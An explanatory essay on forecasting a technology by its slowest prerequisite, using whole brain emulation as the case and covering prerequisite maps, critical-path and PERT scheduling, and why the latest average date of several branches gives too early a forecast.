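# Forecasting a technology by its slowest prerequisite, with whole brain emulation as the case

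## What it means to forecast by bottleneck

Forecasting by bottleneck is a way to estimate when a complex technology will arrive. The forecaster lists everything the technology needs, estimates when each item will be ready, and takes the latest of those dates as the earliest the technology could work. A more common method is to extend the trend of one quantity with a long record, such as the price of computing, until it crosses some threshold.

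The two methods can give very different dates for whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human brain. A forecaster can extend the trend in computing power to estimate when computers will be fast enough to run one. But emulation also requires data about the brain and knowledge of how to turn them into a model, and the computing trend is little guide to when those will be available.

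Forecasts based on computing power alone go back decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known one, though it was about machine intelligence in general, not emulation. In the book chapter *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that the retina is worth about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the whole brain to be 100,000 times larger, which gave 100 million MIPS. He wrote in the same chapter that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extended the curve and predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s.

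Moravec's forecast has held up rather well for hardware. His figure comes to about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single current graphics chip can run at about that speed. The report also estimates that a model of a mouse brain needs roughly the same amount, which shows how much more an emulation may demand than Moravec's efficient vision programs. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Ray Kurzweil expected enough hardware to simulate a human brain by 2020, and the prediction had come true by 2021. The same work puts emulation itself a decade or more later, in the 2030s or 2040s, and identifies the missing prerequisite as a technology for scanning living brain tissue.

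### Prerequisites, branches and bottlenecks

A household orders cabinets, an oven and a stone worktop for a new kitchen. The fitter will start only when all three have arrived. The cabinets arrive on the 3rd of the month, the oven on the 10th and the worktop on the 28th, so the fitter starts on the 28th.

Each delivery is a *prerequisite*. In a technology forecast, a prerequisite is a capability that must exist before the target technology can work. Prerequisites can have their own prerequisites. The mason cannot cut the worktop, for example, until a slab has come from the quarry and somebody has measured the room. A *branch* is one prerequisite together with everything beneath it, and a *prerequisite map* is a diagram of the target, its prerequisites, and their prerequisites in turn. The worktop is the *bottleneck*, the prerequisite whose lateness delays the target. Speeding up any other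 prerequisite does not make the target ready any sooner. If the household pays for express delivery of the oven, the oven arrives a few days earlier, but the kitchen is still finished on the same day.

Now suppose only the oven came with a tracking number, which shows that it will arrive on the 10th. We still couldn't tell everyone that the fitter is coming that day without knowing when the other parts will arrive. Computing power is in a similar position among the prerequisites for emulation, because people have recorded its price and speed for decades, and few of the others have nearly as long a record.

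A forecast from one trend gives the right date in one situation, when the trend belongs to the bottleneck. One way to check is to ask what would happen if someone supplied much more of whatever the trend measures today. The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec such a question in a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998): if the speed of the typical researcher's computer drives progress in AI, could we speed things up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others? Anyone who finds that absurd presumably thinks that something besides computing, perhaps the researchers' ideas, is also in short supply.

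### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Brains process signals with cells called *neurons*, which pass signals to one another at junctions called *synapses*. A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation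 development* (Sandberg, 2014) points out that the model also needs a body, virtual or real.

The word "emulation" comes from computer science and means more than "simulation". A simulation matches what a system does. An emulation matches it by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version. Let a system have a state x(t), which changes under inputs I according to a rule f, and which produces outputs O through a function g:

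x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation if, in addition, F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably cannot be emulated this exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences between the starting states of the copy and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's error only has to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy may then diverge from the original, but no more than that noise could have changed the original's own behaviour.

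In an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, someone trains a language model on a person's diary, and it learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so no amount of computing will turn the model into an emulation.

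Researchers mostly work on small brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. Each step up multiplies the number of neurons by between 450 and 1,250. Success with a fly is therefore still far from success with a mouse, at least for any prerequisite that takes more resources as the number of neurons grows.

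How much computing an emulation needs depends on both the brain's size and how much detail the model must include. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail, assuming that hardware kept improving at its historical rate. Most experts at their workshop expected the necessary level to be one of those below.

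| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons firing, and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| The above, plus voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus concentrations of chemicals in the cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Within the supercomputer column alone, the date varies by 25 years depending on the answer to an open question in neuroscience. So even a forecaster who means to follow only computing has to guess at that answer to know how much computing power emulation needs.

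### The claim to be examined

Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, generalizes this complaint about computing forecasts. He writes that emulation would depend on a complex network of prerequisite technologies ("technology network" is his term for the prerequisite map), and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. The rest may contain slowly developing technologies that would delay emulation, and these may not be obvious. An accurate forecast must therefore account for possible bottlenecks, and finding them requires a detailed description of the network. He adds that even noisy forecasts can be good enough to find bottlenecks, and that researchers who know which technology is the bottleneck can focus their effort where it will affect the date of emulation.

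The first part of this seems right about the forecasts above, which tracked hardware. Tracking a different single prerequisite does not help much. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Ralph Merkle tracked brain mapping instead, and judged that a full map of the connections between cells in a human-sized brain was "only a few decades away". More than three and a half decades later, nobody has such a map of a human brain. Even if Merkle had been exactly right, he would have predicted only the date of the map, which is not itself a running emulation.

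There is also some evidence that data on related technologies can improve on a forecast from a single trend. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) compares two ways of forecasting how fast patenting grows in a given technology. One extends the technology's own past with a standard statistical tool for single series, and the other also uses a network of related technologies. The network forecasts did better in every year, by about 20% on average, even when they used no information about what the related technologies would do next. This is encouraging for Alstott because it supports looking at related technologies, but it does not show that the slowest of them sets the date. Growth in patenting is not the same as the arrival of a finished technology, and technologies can influence one another without either being necessary to the other.

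Sandberg and Bostrom's disagreement with Alstott is mostly about words. They argue that emulation has no obvious bottlenecks because its parts support one another so closely that no one technology has to be complete before work on the others can advance. They are asking whether work can begin on all the parts at once, while Alstott is asking what has to be finished before the target works. A cabinet maker can start before the quarry delivers the stone, but the kitchen can't be finished until the stone arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom accept something close to Alstott's point when they warn that slow progress in one area may hold back the others, partly by reducing demand and funding for their results.

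### Why emulation suits the method

A map of prerequisites needs a definite target, and emulation has one. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with artificial intelligence, where they saw no clear measure of the distance to success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly contrasts scanning resolution and simulation speed with the ambiguous benchmarks used for AI. The target is not exact, since someone still has to decide how faithful a copy must be. Emulation requires the right low-level data and the rules by which the brain's parts change from moment to moment but, at least in principle, no theory of how the whole brain produces thought. These requirements can be listed, and the 2008 roadmap's list has about twenty entries.

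The entries also advance at very different speeds. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, processing power per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four to six years before 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the data rate of recordings from living neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight or nine years. Their estimates for the cost of reconstructing one neuron fall from $16,500 for the original worm connectome of 1986 to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, a tenfold drop every seventeen or eighteen years. These comparisons are rough, because they involve different kinds of quantities and an average over four decades can hide a recent acceleration. Still, the gaps are wide enough that a forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses.

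Money explains part of the difference. Computers improve because a mass market pays for them, regardless of any interest in brain emulation. Microscopy and image processing depend on research budgets and niche uses. Sandberg and Bostrom found weak support and few researchers for the parts that hardly anyone else needs, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a synapse's behavior from an image. They judged these parts the hardest to forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

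This suggests that single-trend forecasts are biased toward early dates. The trend with the best data tends to have a big market behind it, which is a reason to expect that prerequisite to be ready before the others. This is only a tendency, because brain emulation may also require more progress in computing than in anything else. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom still named raw computing power and funding for scanning facilities as the two things most likely to hold back large simulations.

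## How a map of prerequisites is built

A forecaster builds a prerequisite map from the top down, by asking what the target needs, then what each of those things needs, and so on. The work goes in six steps:

1. State the target so that a test could show whether someone has reached it.
2. Ask what must be true for the target to work. Each answer becomes a *node*, an entry on the map.
3. Ask the same question about each node.
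4. Where several nodes sit beneath another, mark whether it needs all of them or any one of them.
5. Stop dividing a node once somebody can measure it or forecast it.
6. Next to each node at the bottom, write its present level, the level the target requires, and who pays for its progress.

Sandberg and Bostrom did much of this for whole brain emulation in their 2008 roadmap. Their diagram doesn't distinguish prerequisites that are all needed from alternatives where any one is enough. It also leaves out the present and required levels for each prerequisite, but other chapters of the roadmap give many of these.

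### A target that someone can test

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several grades of success. A complete scan of a brain, or a database of its parts, is a milestone but not yet an emulation. A functional emulation has to produce activity typical of the species, such as the slow rhythms of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation has to show the species' full range of behaviour and learning. An individual emulation has to produce activity more like that of the original brain than that of any other. Researchers could test this last grade fairly directly in animals by training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to.

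The choice of grade affects every prerequisite below it on the map. In some small animals, scientists can recognise the same neuron in different individuals and so pool measurements from many animals. Pooled data may be enough to emulate a generic worm, but not an individual whose memories depend on the particular strengths of its synapses. The map for an individual emulation therefore needs to include a way to get those strengths from a single brain.

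Zanichelli and colleagues also define the target more precisely. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, and they set minimum requirements for an emulation on scales such as the accuracy of the connections and the variety of cell types. They measure separately how closely the model's predictions match the real brain, so a model could qualify as an emulation even if its predictions are poor.

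A testable target may still be impossible to reach. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has some level of detail below which the finer workings stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid, however, without simulating the small scale too. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The assumption belongs on the map, but it differs from the other nodes because more funding can help researchers test it but can't make it true.

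### The roadmap's twenty capabilities

The roadmap divides emulation into three main capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating the model. It breaks these into twenty entries. The right-hand column below lists those Sandberg and Bostrom considered relatively specific to emulation.

| Main capability | Part | Entries that other fields also support | Entries mostly specific to emulation |
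|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Preparation and handling | Fixing the tissue | Handling the pieces of tissue |
| Scanning | Imaging | Resolution | Covering the whole volume; detecting functional information |
| Translation | Image processing | Correcting distortions; filling in missing data; removing noise; tracing | |
| Translation | Scan interpretation | Storing the results in a database | Identifying cell types; identifying synapses; estimating parameters |
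| Translation | Software model | Mathematical model; efficient implementation | |
| Simulation | Computer | Storage; bandwidth; processor power | |
| Simulation | Surroundings | Simulated body; simulated environment | |

In this list, "functional information" means whatever affects how the tissue behaves, other than its shape. "Parameters" are the numbers the model needs for each cell and synapse, such as the strength of a connection. The roadmap's diagram also shows a twenty-first entry, connectivity identification, which the accompanying table includes under synapses.

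The text around the diagram also lists three supporting areas that emulation likely requires: methods for validating each step, detailed knowledge of low-level neuroscience, and large-scale automated experiments. The diagram has no nodes for these, so someone who copied only the diagram would miss them, which is a small version of the mistake that Alstott finds in most forecasts.

Emulation needs all twenty entries, but some entries can be met in more than one way. The roadmap's chapter on scanning compares eighteen imaging methods, and researchers who want the shapes and connections of neurons need just one that resolves about 5 nanometres in at least two directions and works on a large enough scale. A forecaster who marked all eighteen as necessary would conclude that emulation had to wait for atomic-beam microscopy, which in 2008 had not yet produced a high-resolution image. Similarly,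 the emulation could have either a virtual body or a robot one.

Sandberg and Bostrom drew the diagram again to show what drives each technology. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, drives processor power, storage and bandwidth. Games, virtual reality and medical simulation bring commercial money to simulated bodies and environments. Research budgets support microscopy, image processing and mathematical models of neurons. The remaining group is labelled "WBE specific?" and, according to the text, consists of the six entries in the right-hand column, connectivity identification, and large-scale neuroscience. The six entries are all in scanning and translation.

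These labels are rough and can change when a forecaster divides a node further. For example, imaging the whole volume of a brain is on the emulation-specific list, but one way to do it faster is to use electron microscopes with many beams. In 2008 the semiconductor industry was driving the development of multi-beam machines to draw finer circuits on chips.

The same node shows how to fill in present and required levels. A single beam could then record about a million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. The roadmap's plan for imaging a human brain in just under four years requires a million million per second, even if only a tenth of the tissue needs full resolution. The plan closes this million-fold gap with a thousand microscopes, each with a thousand beams. Increasing the number of microscopes is a matter of buying more machines, but putting a thousand beams in each depended on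 a machine still in development, which the roadmap expected within ten years.

### One branch followed to the bottom

The strength of a synapse is how strongly a signal in one neuron affects the next. On the map, estimating it is part of parameter estimation, which is part of scan interpretation, which is part of translation. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating parameters from images the hardest and least understood problem in interpretation.

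A researcher can measure the strength of a connection between two neurons in living tissue by making the first neuron fire and recording the response in the second. In a slice of dead tissue, they have to infer the strength from other clues, so the map must list what has to be true for that inference to work.

The software has to find the synapse, which looks feasible. In an electron microscope image, a synapse appears as a cluster of tiny sacs beside a dark band on the cell membrane. The software then has to tell whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and the thickness of the band helps with this. Synapses with a thick band on the receiving side, which make up 75–95% of those in the cortex, mostly excite, while those with a thin band appear to inhibit, though there are exceptions.

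The strength of a synapse is harder to determine. Learning can change a synapse's size and curvature, so its shape gives some information about its strength. But many synapses are "silent" because their membranes lack a receptor protein called the AMPA receptor. Stimulation can make silent synapses active, but the two kinds look the same in electron microscope images. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that emulation may require detecting at least AMPA receptors directly.

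This branch of the map therefore splits in two. Either researchers find a visible sign of synaptic strength that they have missed so far, or the scan has to identify molecules as well as shapes. For the second route, the roadmap suggests array tomography. Technicians attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins in a thin slice, photograph it, wash the antibodies off and repeat with others, then image the slice with an electron microscope. The forecaster now needs to know how much tissue a laboratory can label for AMPA receptors per day, and with what error rate. Laboratories can measure both, so the forecaster can stop dividing this prerequisite into smaller ones.

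This branch of translation ultimately depends on scanning, because it requires detecting receptors, which the diagram places under "functional information" on its other side. The map is a network whose branches share nodes, so a forecaster who estimated the two branches separately would treat one possible delay as two unrelated ones. The example also shows why a node's name is a poor guide to what it needs, since "translation" suggests only software, and software cannot recover a receptor that left no trace in the image.

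The same choice came up again fifteen years later. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the Oxford researcher David Dalrymple argued at the workshop that electron microscopy with a stain for fats would not work. He thought expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until fine detail is visible under a light microscope, might reveal the receptors at synapses if combined with fluorescent antibodies.

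### Work that must wait, and work that only has to be finished

Two nodes, A and B, can be *sequential* or *joint*. They are sequential if work on B can't start until A is finished, and joint if people can work on them at the same time but the target needs both. In the kitchen example, the slab and the worktop are sequential because the mason can't cut the worktop until the slab arrives. The oven and the cabinets are joint. The durations of sequential steps add up, while a joint group is ready when its last member is.

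Sandberg and Bostrom claim that whole brain emulation has no obvious bottlenecks, because they found few capabilities whose development can't begin until another is complete. For instance, the methods of 2008 for fixing and handling tissue were probably not good enough for a whole brain, but they were good enough for people to start developing three-dimensional microscopy on small samples. Developing software to interpret scans requires some scans, but researchers already had them.

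Emulation still needs every prerequisite, even if work on all of them starts on time. If everything else were complete but nobody could estimate the strength of a synapse, there would be no emulation.

The paper doesn't really deny this. Just before the claim, it says that "the bottleneck appears to be more on the image processing and interpretation side" than in the supply of data, and elsewhere it discusses what would follow if scanning turned out to be the bottleneck. The claim would be wrong about dates, so it seems fairest to read it as advice to organise research by working on everything at once, because hardly anything has to wait.

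The roadmap's steps also depend on one another in sequence more than the passage suggests. The roadmap divides the effort into two phases, and the second begins only when an automated pipeline can take in a piece of tissue and produce a simulation of it. Researchers would then move up from worms or other invertebrates to mice, larger mammals and finally humans. Some of these steps might be optional, and the roadmap allows for a first emulated organism more complex than a worm. But a forecaster who assumed that the two phases would run at the same time would predict too early a date.

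One technology can help another without being a prerequisite for it, and the two relations are easy to confuse. Better microscopes and better image processing, for example, each make the other more useful. Such help is worth recording because it affects how fast each technology improves, but drawing it as a dependence on the map creates bottlenecks that don't exist.

### How the map changes with its maker's choices

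The most important choice is how much detail the emulation has to include. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from whole modules of thought down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was levels 4 to 6, the three rows of the earlier table on computing power, which range from firing and synapses to chemical concentrations. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to go down to levels 8 and 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

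Moving from one level to the next changes the requirements on several branches at once, by very different amounts. From level 4 to level 5, the processing requirement grows ten-thousandfold, while memory grows by a quarter, from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes. From level 5 to level 6, processing grows a thousandfold and memory a hundredfold.

On the scanning branch, the kind of work required depends on how detailed the emulation must be. For levels 4 and 5, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that microscopes already had the resolution, and that the remaining work was mostly to handle more tissue and more data. For anything more detailed, sharper pictures would be of little use. The scan would have to detect chemicals throughout the brain, which they describe as a major research challenge. The range of levels the workshop considered likely includes both cases, so scanning could be an engineering problem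 or one that may need a new kind of instrument.

A coarse mathematical model of the brain needs less computing than a detailed one but more understanding, because its maker has to know what the omitted details would have done. The basic mechanics of molecules are well understood, while the functions of whole brain areas are probably very complicated. The first emulation may need more detail than later ones, since nobody will yet know what can be left out. No level of detail is easiest on every branch of the map, and the slowest prerequisite may change with the level. An average such as "level 5, give or take one" is therefore not much use to a forecaster, who does better to draw a separate map for each level and say how likely each one is.

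The size of the nodes also matters, because a large node can hide a slow step. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a block of 10 cubic millimetres, about what researchers would need to study one well-known circuit in the visual cortex. A prototype machine at Harvard could have cut the block into slices in about three months, but imaging every slice at full resolution would have taken about 200 years. If a map had only one node for "scan the block", a forecaster who measured progress in cutting would think the node nearly ready. Splitting the node also shows how to reduce the imaging time. The machine keeps its slices on a tape, so researchers can image everything coarsely, then image in detail only the thousandth part that contains their circuit. This would help less with a whole brain, because so much of it needs full resolution.

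Tracing is a more recent example. In 2008, people still traced cell membranes largely by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, one person would need more than 100,000 years of unbroken work to trace a cubic millimetre, so the need for automation was obvious. But people still have to correct the software's errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat this proofreading as a separate bottleneck. The 2008 map has no separate entry for proofreading, which falls under "tracing", so a forecaster who measured only the software's speed would miss it.

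Finally, a map can leave something out. At the 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that other speakers had ignored glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which he put at 80% of the cells in the cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom had considered glia in their roadmap and rated them a "possible" requirement and a minor problem to implement, because they would increase storage at least tenfold but change too slowly to add as much processing. Jolivet worried that there are no computational models of what glia do. The disagreement is partly about which prerequisite glia would make harder to meet. Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating the demands on the computer, while Jolivet was looking at the mathematical model, where extra hardware doesn't help.

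### The division of 2025

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still uses the 2008 scheme, describing emulation in terms of scanning, translation and computing. In 2023 Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, wrote that it knew of no comprehensive evaluation since the roadmap. It also publishes its own maps, called "tech trees", for neurotechnology and other fields. These show capabilities, bottlenecks and the people working on them, so that newcomers and funders can see where they might help.

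Zanichelli and colleagues divide the problem differently, into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment", which means running the model and connecting it to a body. The biggest change is that recording the activity of living neurons is one of the three main capabilities in the 2025 report, whereas on the 2008 map function appears as a property that a scan should detect in preserved tissue.

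Recording brain activity has its own branch for two reasons. Structure leaves many of a model's parameters undetermined, and recordings help to set them. To test the finished model, researchers also need recordings that they did not use to fit it. Recording a brain without intervening may not be enough, because different parameters can produce the same activity. The roadmap had already reported this for single neurons, where different sets of electrical properties gave the same firing. The 2025 paper therefore calls for experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure how the others respond.

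Separating function from structure matters because the two have to be measured under different physical conditions. A laboratory can keep preserved tissue for as long as it likes and image its structure slowly, but function has to be recorded in a living brain while it works, all at once and without too much damage. A forecaster who saw steady progress in "scanning" could easily miss that nearly all of it was in imaging preserved tissue.

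Building the map also reveals a requirement that belongs to neither the recording branch nor the wiring branch. To learn how structure relates to activity, researchers need both kinds of data from the same animal. Recording activity in one fish and mapping the wiring of another would advance both branches without meeting this requirement. The recording has to come first, because mapping destroys the brain.

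The older map is still better in some ways. For example, it lists storage, bandwidth and processor power separately. This matters because the 2025 authors name memory and the connections between processors, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware limits on emulating a mammal's brain.

How much recording a human emulation needs depends on whether a neuron's behaviour can be predicted from its structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules for this prediction from small animals, then use them to fill in the parameters of brains too large to record. If this works, only the small animals need complete recordings. If it fails, researchers may have to record most of the neurons in a living human brain. Current recordings of single human neurons come from clinical settings and cover only tiny volumes.

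## Why the last prerequisite to arrive sets the date

A forecaster who has estimated a date for every node at the bottom of the map still has to combine them into a date for the target. Three rules do this:

- If a node needs all of the prerequisites beneath it, it is ready when the last of them is, so its date is the maximum of theirs.
- If any one of them is enough, the node is ready when the first of them is, so its date is the minimum.
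- If one step can't start until another has finished, their durations add.

The forecaster applies these rules from the bottom of the map up to the target. Where all the prerequisites are needed, the last one to arrive sets the date, because on any earlier day at least one is still missing. The rule has exceptions, such as when somebody finds a way to do without the missing part.

Two groups of project planners worked all this out almost simultaneously in the late 1950s, according to *Project network models past, present, and future*. One was at the chemical company DuPont, which wanted better schedules for its engineering projects and had help from the computer maker Remington Rand. Kelley and Walker, who belonged to this group, describe its *critical path method* in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). The other group worked for the US Navy on the Polaris missile. *Application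 of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) describes its system, PERT (Program Evaluation Research Task).

Both groups drew a project as a network of jobs joined at *events*, the moments when some jobs are complete and others can begin. Kelley and Walker calculate the earliest possible time t(j) of each event j from the events just before it:

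t(j) = max over i of [t(i) + y(i, j)]

Here y(i, j) is the duration of the job that leads from event i to event j, and the project starts at time 0. The formula adds up the durations along each path and takes the largest total where paths meet. For example, the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) includes an event with two paths into it. One path takes 47 weeks plus 11, and the other takes 70 plus 15. The event can't happen before week 85, even though the shorter path finishes 27 weeks earlier.

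Every job in the Navy's model had to be done, so the model had no rule for taking the shortest time. But the report notes that if a team tries several alternatives at once and abandons the rest when one succeeds, the planner should use the shortest time instead of the longest.

Before PERT, the office summarised progress on charts that gave each part of the missile a rating such as "good shape" or "minor weakness". According to the report, a small milestone could slip without anybody noticing that it would delay an important one, because no network showed which events depended on which. The office estimated that the whole programme might need more than 5,000 events, too many for anyone to track without a computer.

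### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose work on every branch of an emulation project starts today, and each number is how many years it takes to develop a capability.

| Part of the map | What it needs | Ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A new microscope (4 years), then enough of them to scan a brain (10 years) | 4 + 10 = 14 years |
| Function | Either recording from living neurons (25 years) or inference from structure (18 years) | min(25, 18) = 18 years |
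| Interpretation | Both tracing (6 years) and function (18 years) | max(6, 18) = 18 years |
| Hardware | Faster computers (12 years) | 12 years |
| Emulation | Scanning, interpretation and hardware, then integration (3 years) | max(14, 18, 12) + 3 = 21 years |

The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest and so sets the finishing date. Here it is inference followed by integration. *Slack* is how late a branch can be without delaying the target. Scanning has 4 years of slack, hardware has 6 and tracing has 12. The two steps within scanning share their 4 years, so if the microscope is 4 years late, any delay in building the rest will delay the emulation.

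The next table shows how the date responds when one or two of the figures change.

| Change | Scanning | Interpretation | Hardware | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 18 | 12 | 21 |
| Halve the 10-year scanning step | 9 | 18 | 12 | 21 |
| Cut inference from 18 years to 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Make both of these changes | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Inference turns out to be impossible | 14 | 25 | 12 | 28 |

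Halving the 10-year scanning step alone doesn't change the date, because inference is the bottleneck. Cutting inference from 18 years to 12 saves only 4 years, because scanning then becomes the bottleneck. Once inference takes 12 years, halving the scanning step saves another 2. The time saved by a faster microscope therefore depends on how long the other branches take.

Integration comes after all the branches are finished, so unlike them it is on the critical path whichever branch is last. Each year saved on it brings the emulation a year closer.

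Recording takes 25 years, longer than any other step, but it isn't the bottleneck because inference offers an alternative. A forecaster who overlooked inference would predict emulation in 28 years instead of 21. Recording still has some value as a backup, since without it emulation would be impossible if inference failed.

### The chance that everything is ready

Nobody knows such figures exactly, so a forecaster might give a probability that each branch will be ready by some date. Suppose that emulation needs ten branches, and each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2050. If the branches are independent, so that learning that one was late wouldn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all ten are ready is the product of the separate chances:

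0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

For a 90% chance of having all ten prerequisites by 2050, each would need a chance of about 99%. If each had an even chance, the chance of having all ten would be about one in a thousand. A forecaster could therefore believe that each prerequisite is as likely as not to exist by 2050 and still be nearly certain that emulation won't.

Real branches are unlikely to be fully independent. A large increase in neuroscience funding could speed up several at once. Branches can also share a node, as interpretation and scanning do if both depend on detecting receptors at synapses. If the ten branches were perfectly correlated, so that either all or none were ready by 2050, the chance of having all ten by then would be 90%.

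Positive correlation of this kind puts the chance that every branch is ready between 35% and 90%. The chance can fall below 35% if branches compete for the same money or researchers, because progress on one may slow another. In the most extreme case, a different branch is late in each tenth of the possible futures, so each branch has a 90% chance of being ready but there is no chance that all of them are.

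Forecasters can still multiply probabilities when the branches are correlated, as long as they estimate each branch's chance given that the earlier ones are ready. For the tenth branch, they should estimate how likely it is to be ready by 2050 if the other nine are. This matters especially for a detailed map, because a forecaster who splits one node into five parts and gives each 90% out of habit cuts that node's chance to 59% without having learned anything about the technology.

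Correlation makes it more likely that all of a technology's joint prerequisites will be met, but less likely that at least one of several alternatives will work. Suppose there are five ways to learn a synapse's strength, and each has a 30% chance of working by 2050. If they are independent, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one works is 83%. If the same obstacle would defeat them all, the chance is only 30%.

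### Why the latest average date is too early

Averaging each branch's possible dates and then taking the latest average gives too early a forecast, even if every average is correct.

Suppose the target needs two branches, each equally likely to be ready in 2040 or 2060, independently of the other. Each branch's average date is 2050. The target is ready in 2040 only if both branches are early, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one branch is late, and the target has to wait until 2060. Its average date is therefore 2055, five years later than the average for either branch.

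The same holds for any number of branches and any spread of dates. In every possible future, the target arrives no earlier than any of its branches, so its average date is no earlier than the latest of the branches' average dates. The two are equal only if no other branch ever arrives later than the one with the latest average.

The size of the error depends on the number of branches. Suppose that every branch averages 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that the dates are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve). Each branch then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2040 and 2060. *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (Van Slyke, 1963) tabulates the standard results for this case. The averages below are those results converted into years.

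| Number of branches | Average date of the last to arrive | Standard deviation of that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2050 | 10 years |
| 2 | 2056 | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 2058 | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 2062 | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 2065 | 5.9 years |

With more branches, the average date when all are complete gets later, but its spread narrows. The date when ten independent branches are all complete is therefore less uncertain than the date for any one of them. The spread would narrow less if the branches were correlated.

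For two branches there is an exact formula. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, worked it out for normal distributions, including correlated ones, and also gave approximations for more than two. Let the branches have averages μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. The later of the two then has the average

μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α),

where a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. Φ(α) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below α, and φ(α) is the height of the curve at that point. The quantity a measures how much the gap between the two dates can vary.

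If the two averages are equal, the formula reduces to the shared average plus about 0.4a. For two independent branches that both average 2050, with standard deviations of 10 years, a is about 14 years and the later date averages 5.6 years after 2050. A correlation of 0.5 reduces that delay to 4 years, and a perfect correlation eliminates it.

The delay also shrinks quickly as the averages move apart. If one branch averages 2050 and an independent one averages 2045, the later of the two averages about 2053 or 2054. If the second branch averages 2030 instead, the delay is only about six months. The delay therefore depends on how many branches have a real chance of being last. A map with twenty nodes has almost no bias of this kind if one node is decades behind the rest.

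PERT's estimates were biased toward early dates. The Navy's team asked engineers for an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration for each job and converted the three into an average and a measure of spread. Their report correctly defines the time of an event as the greatest of the uncertain times leading into it, but their calculation used only the path with the longest average. Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, gave a better approximation. His estimate is still too low, but it is never worse than the one from averages and usually much better.

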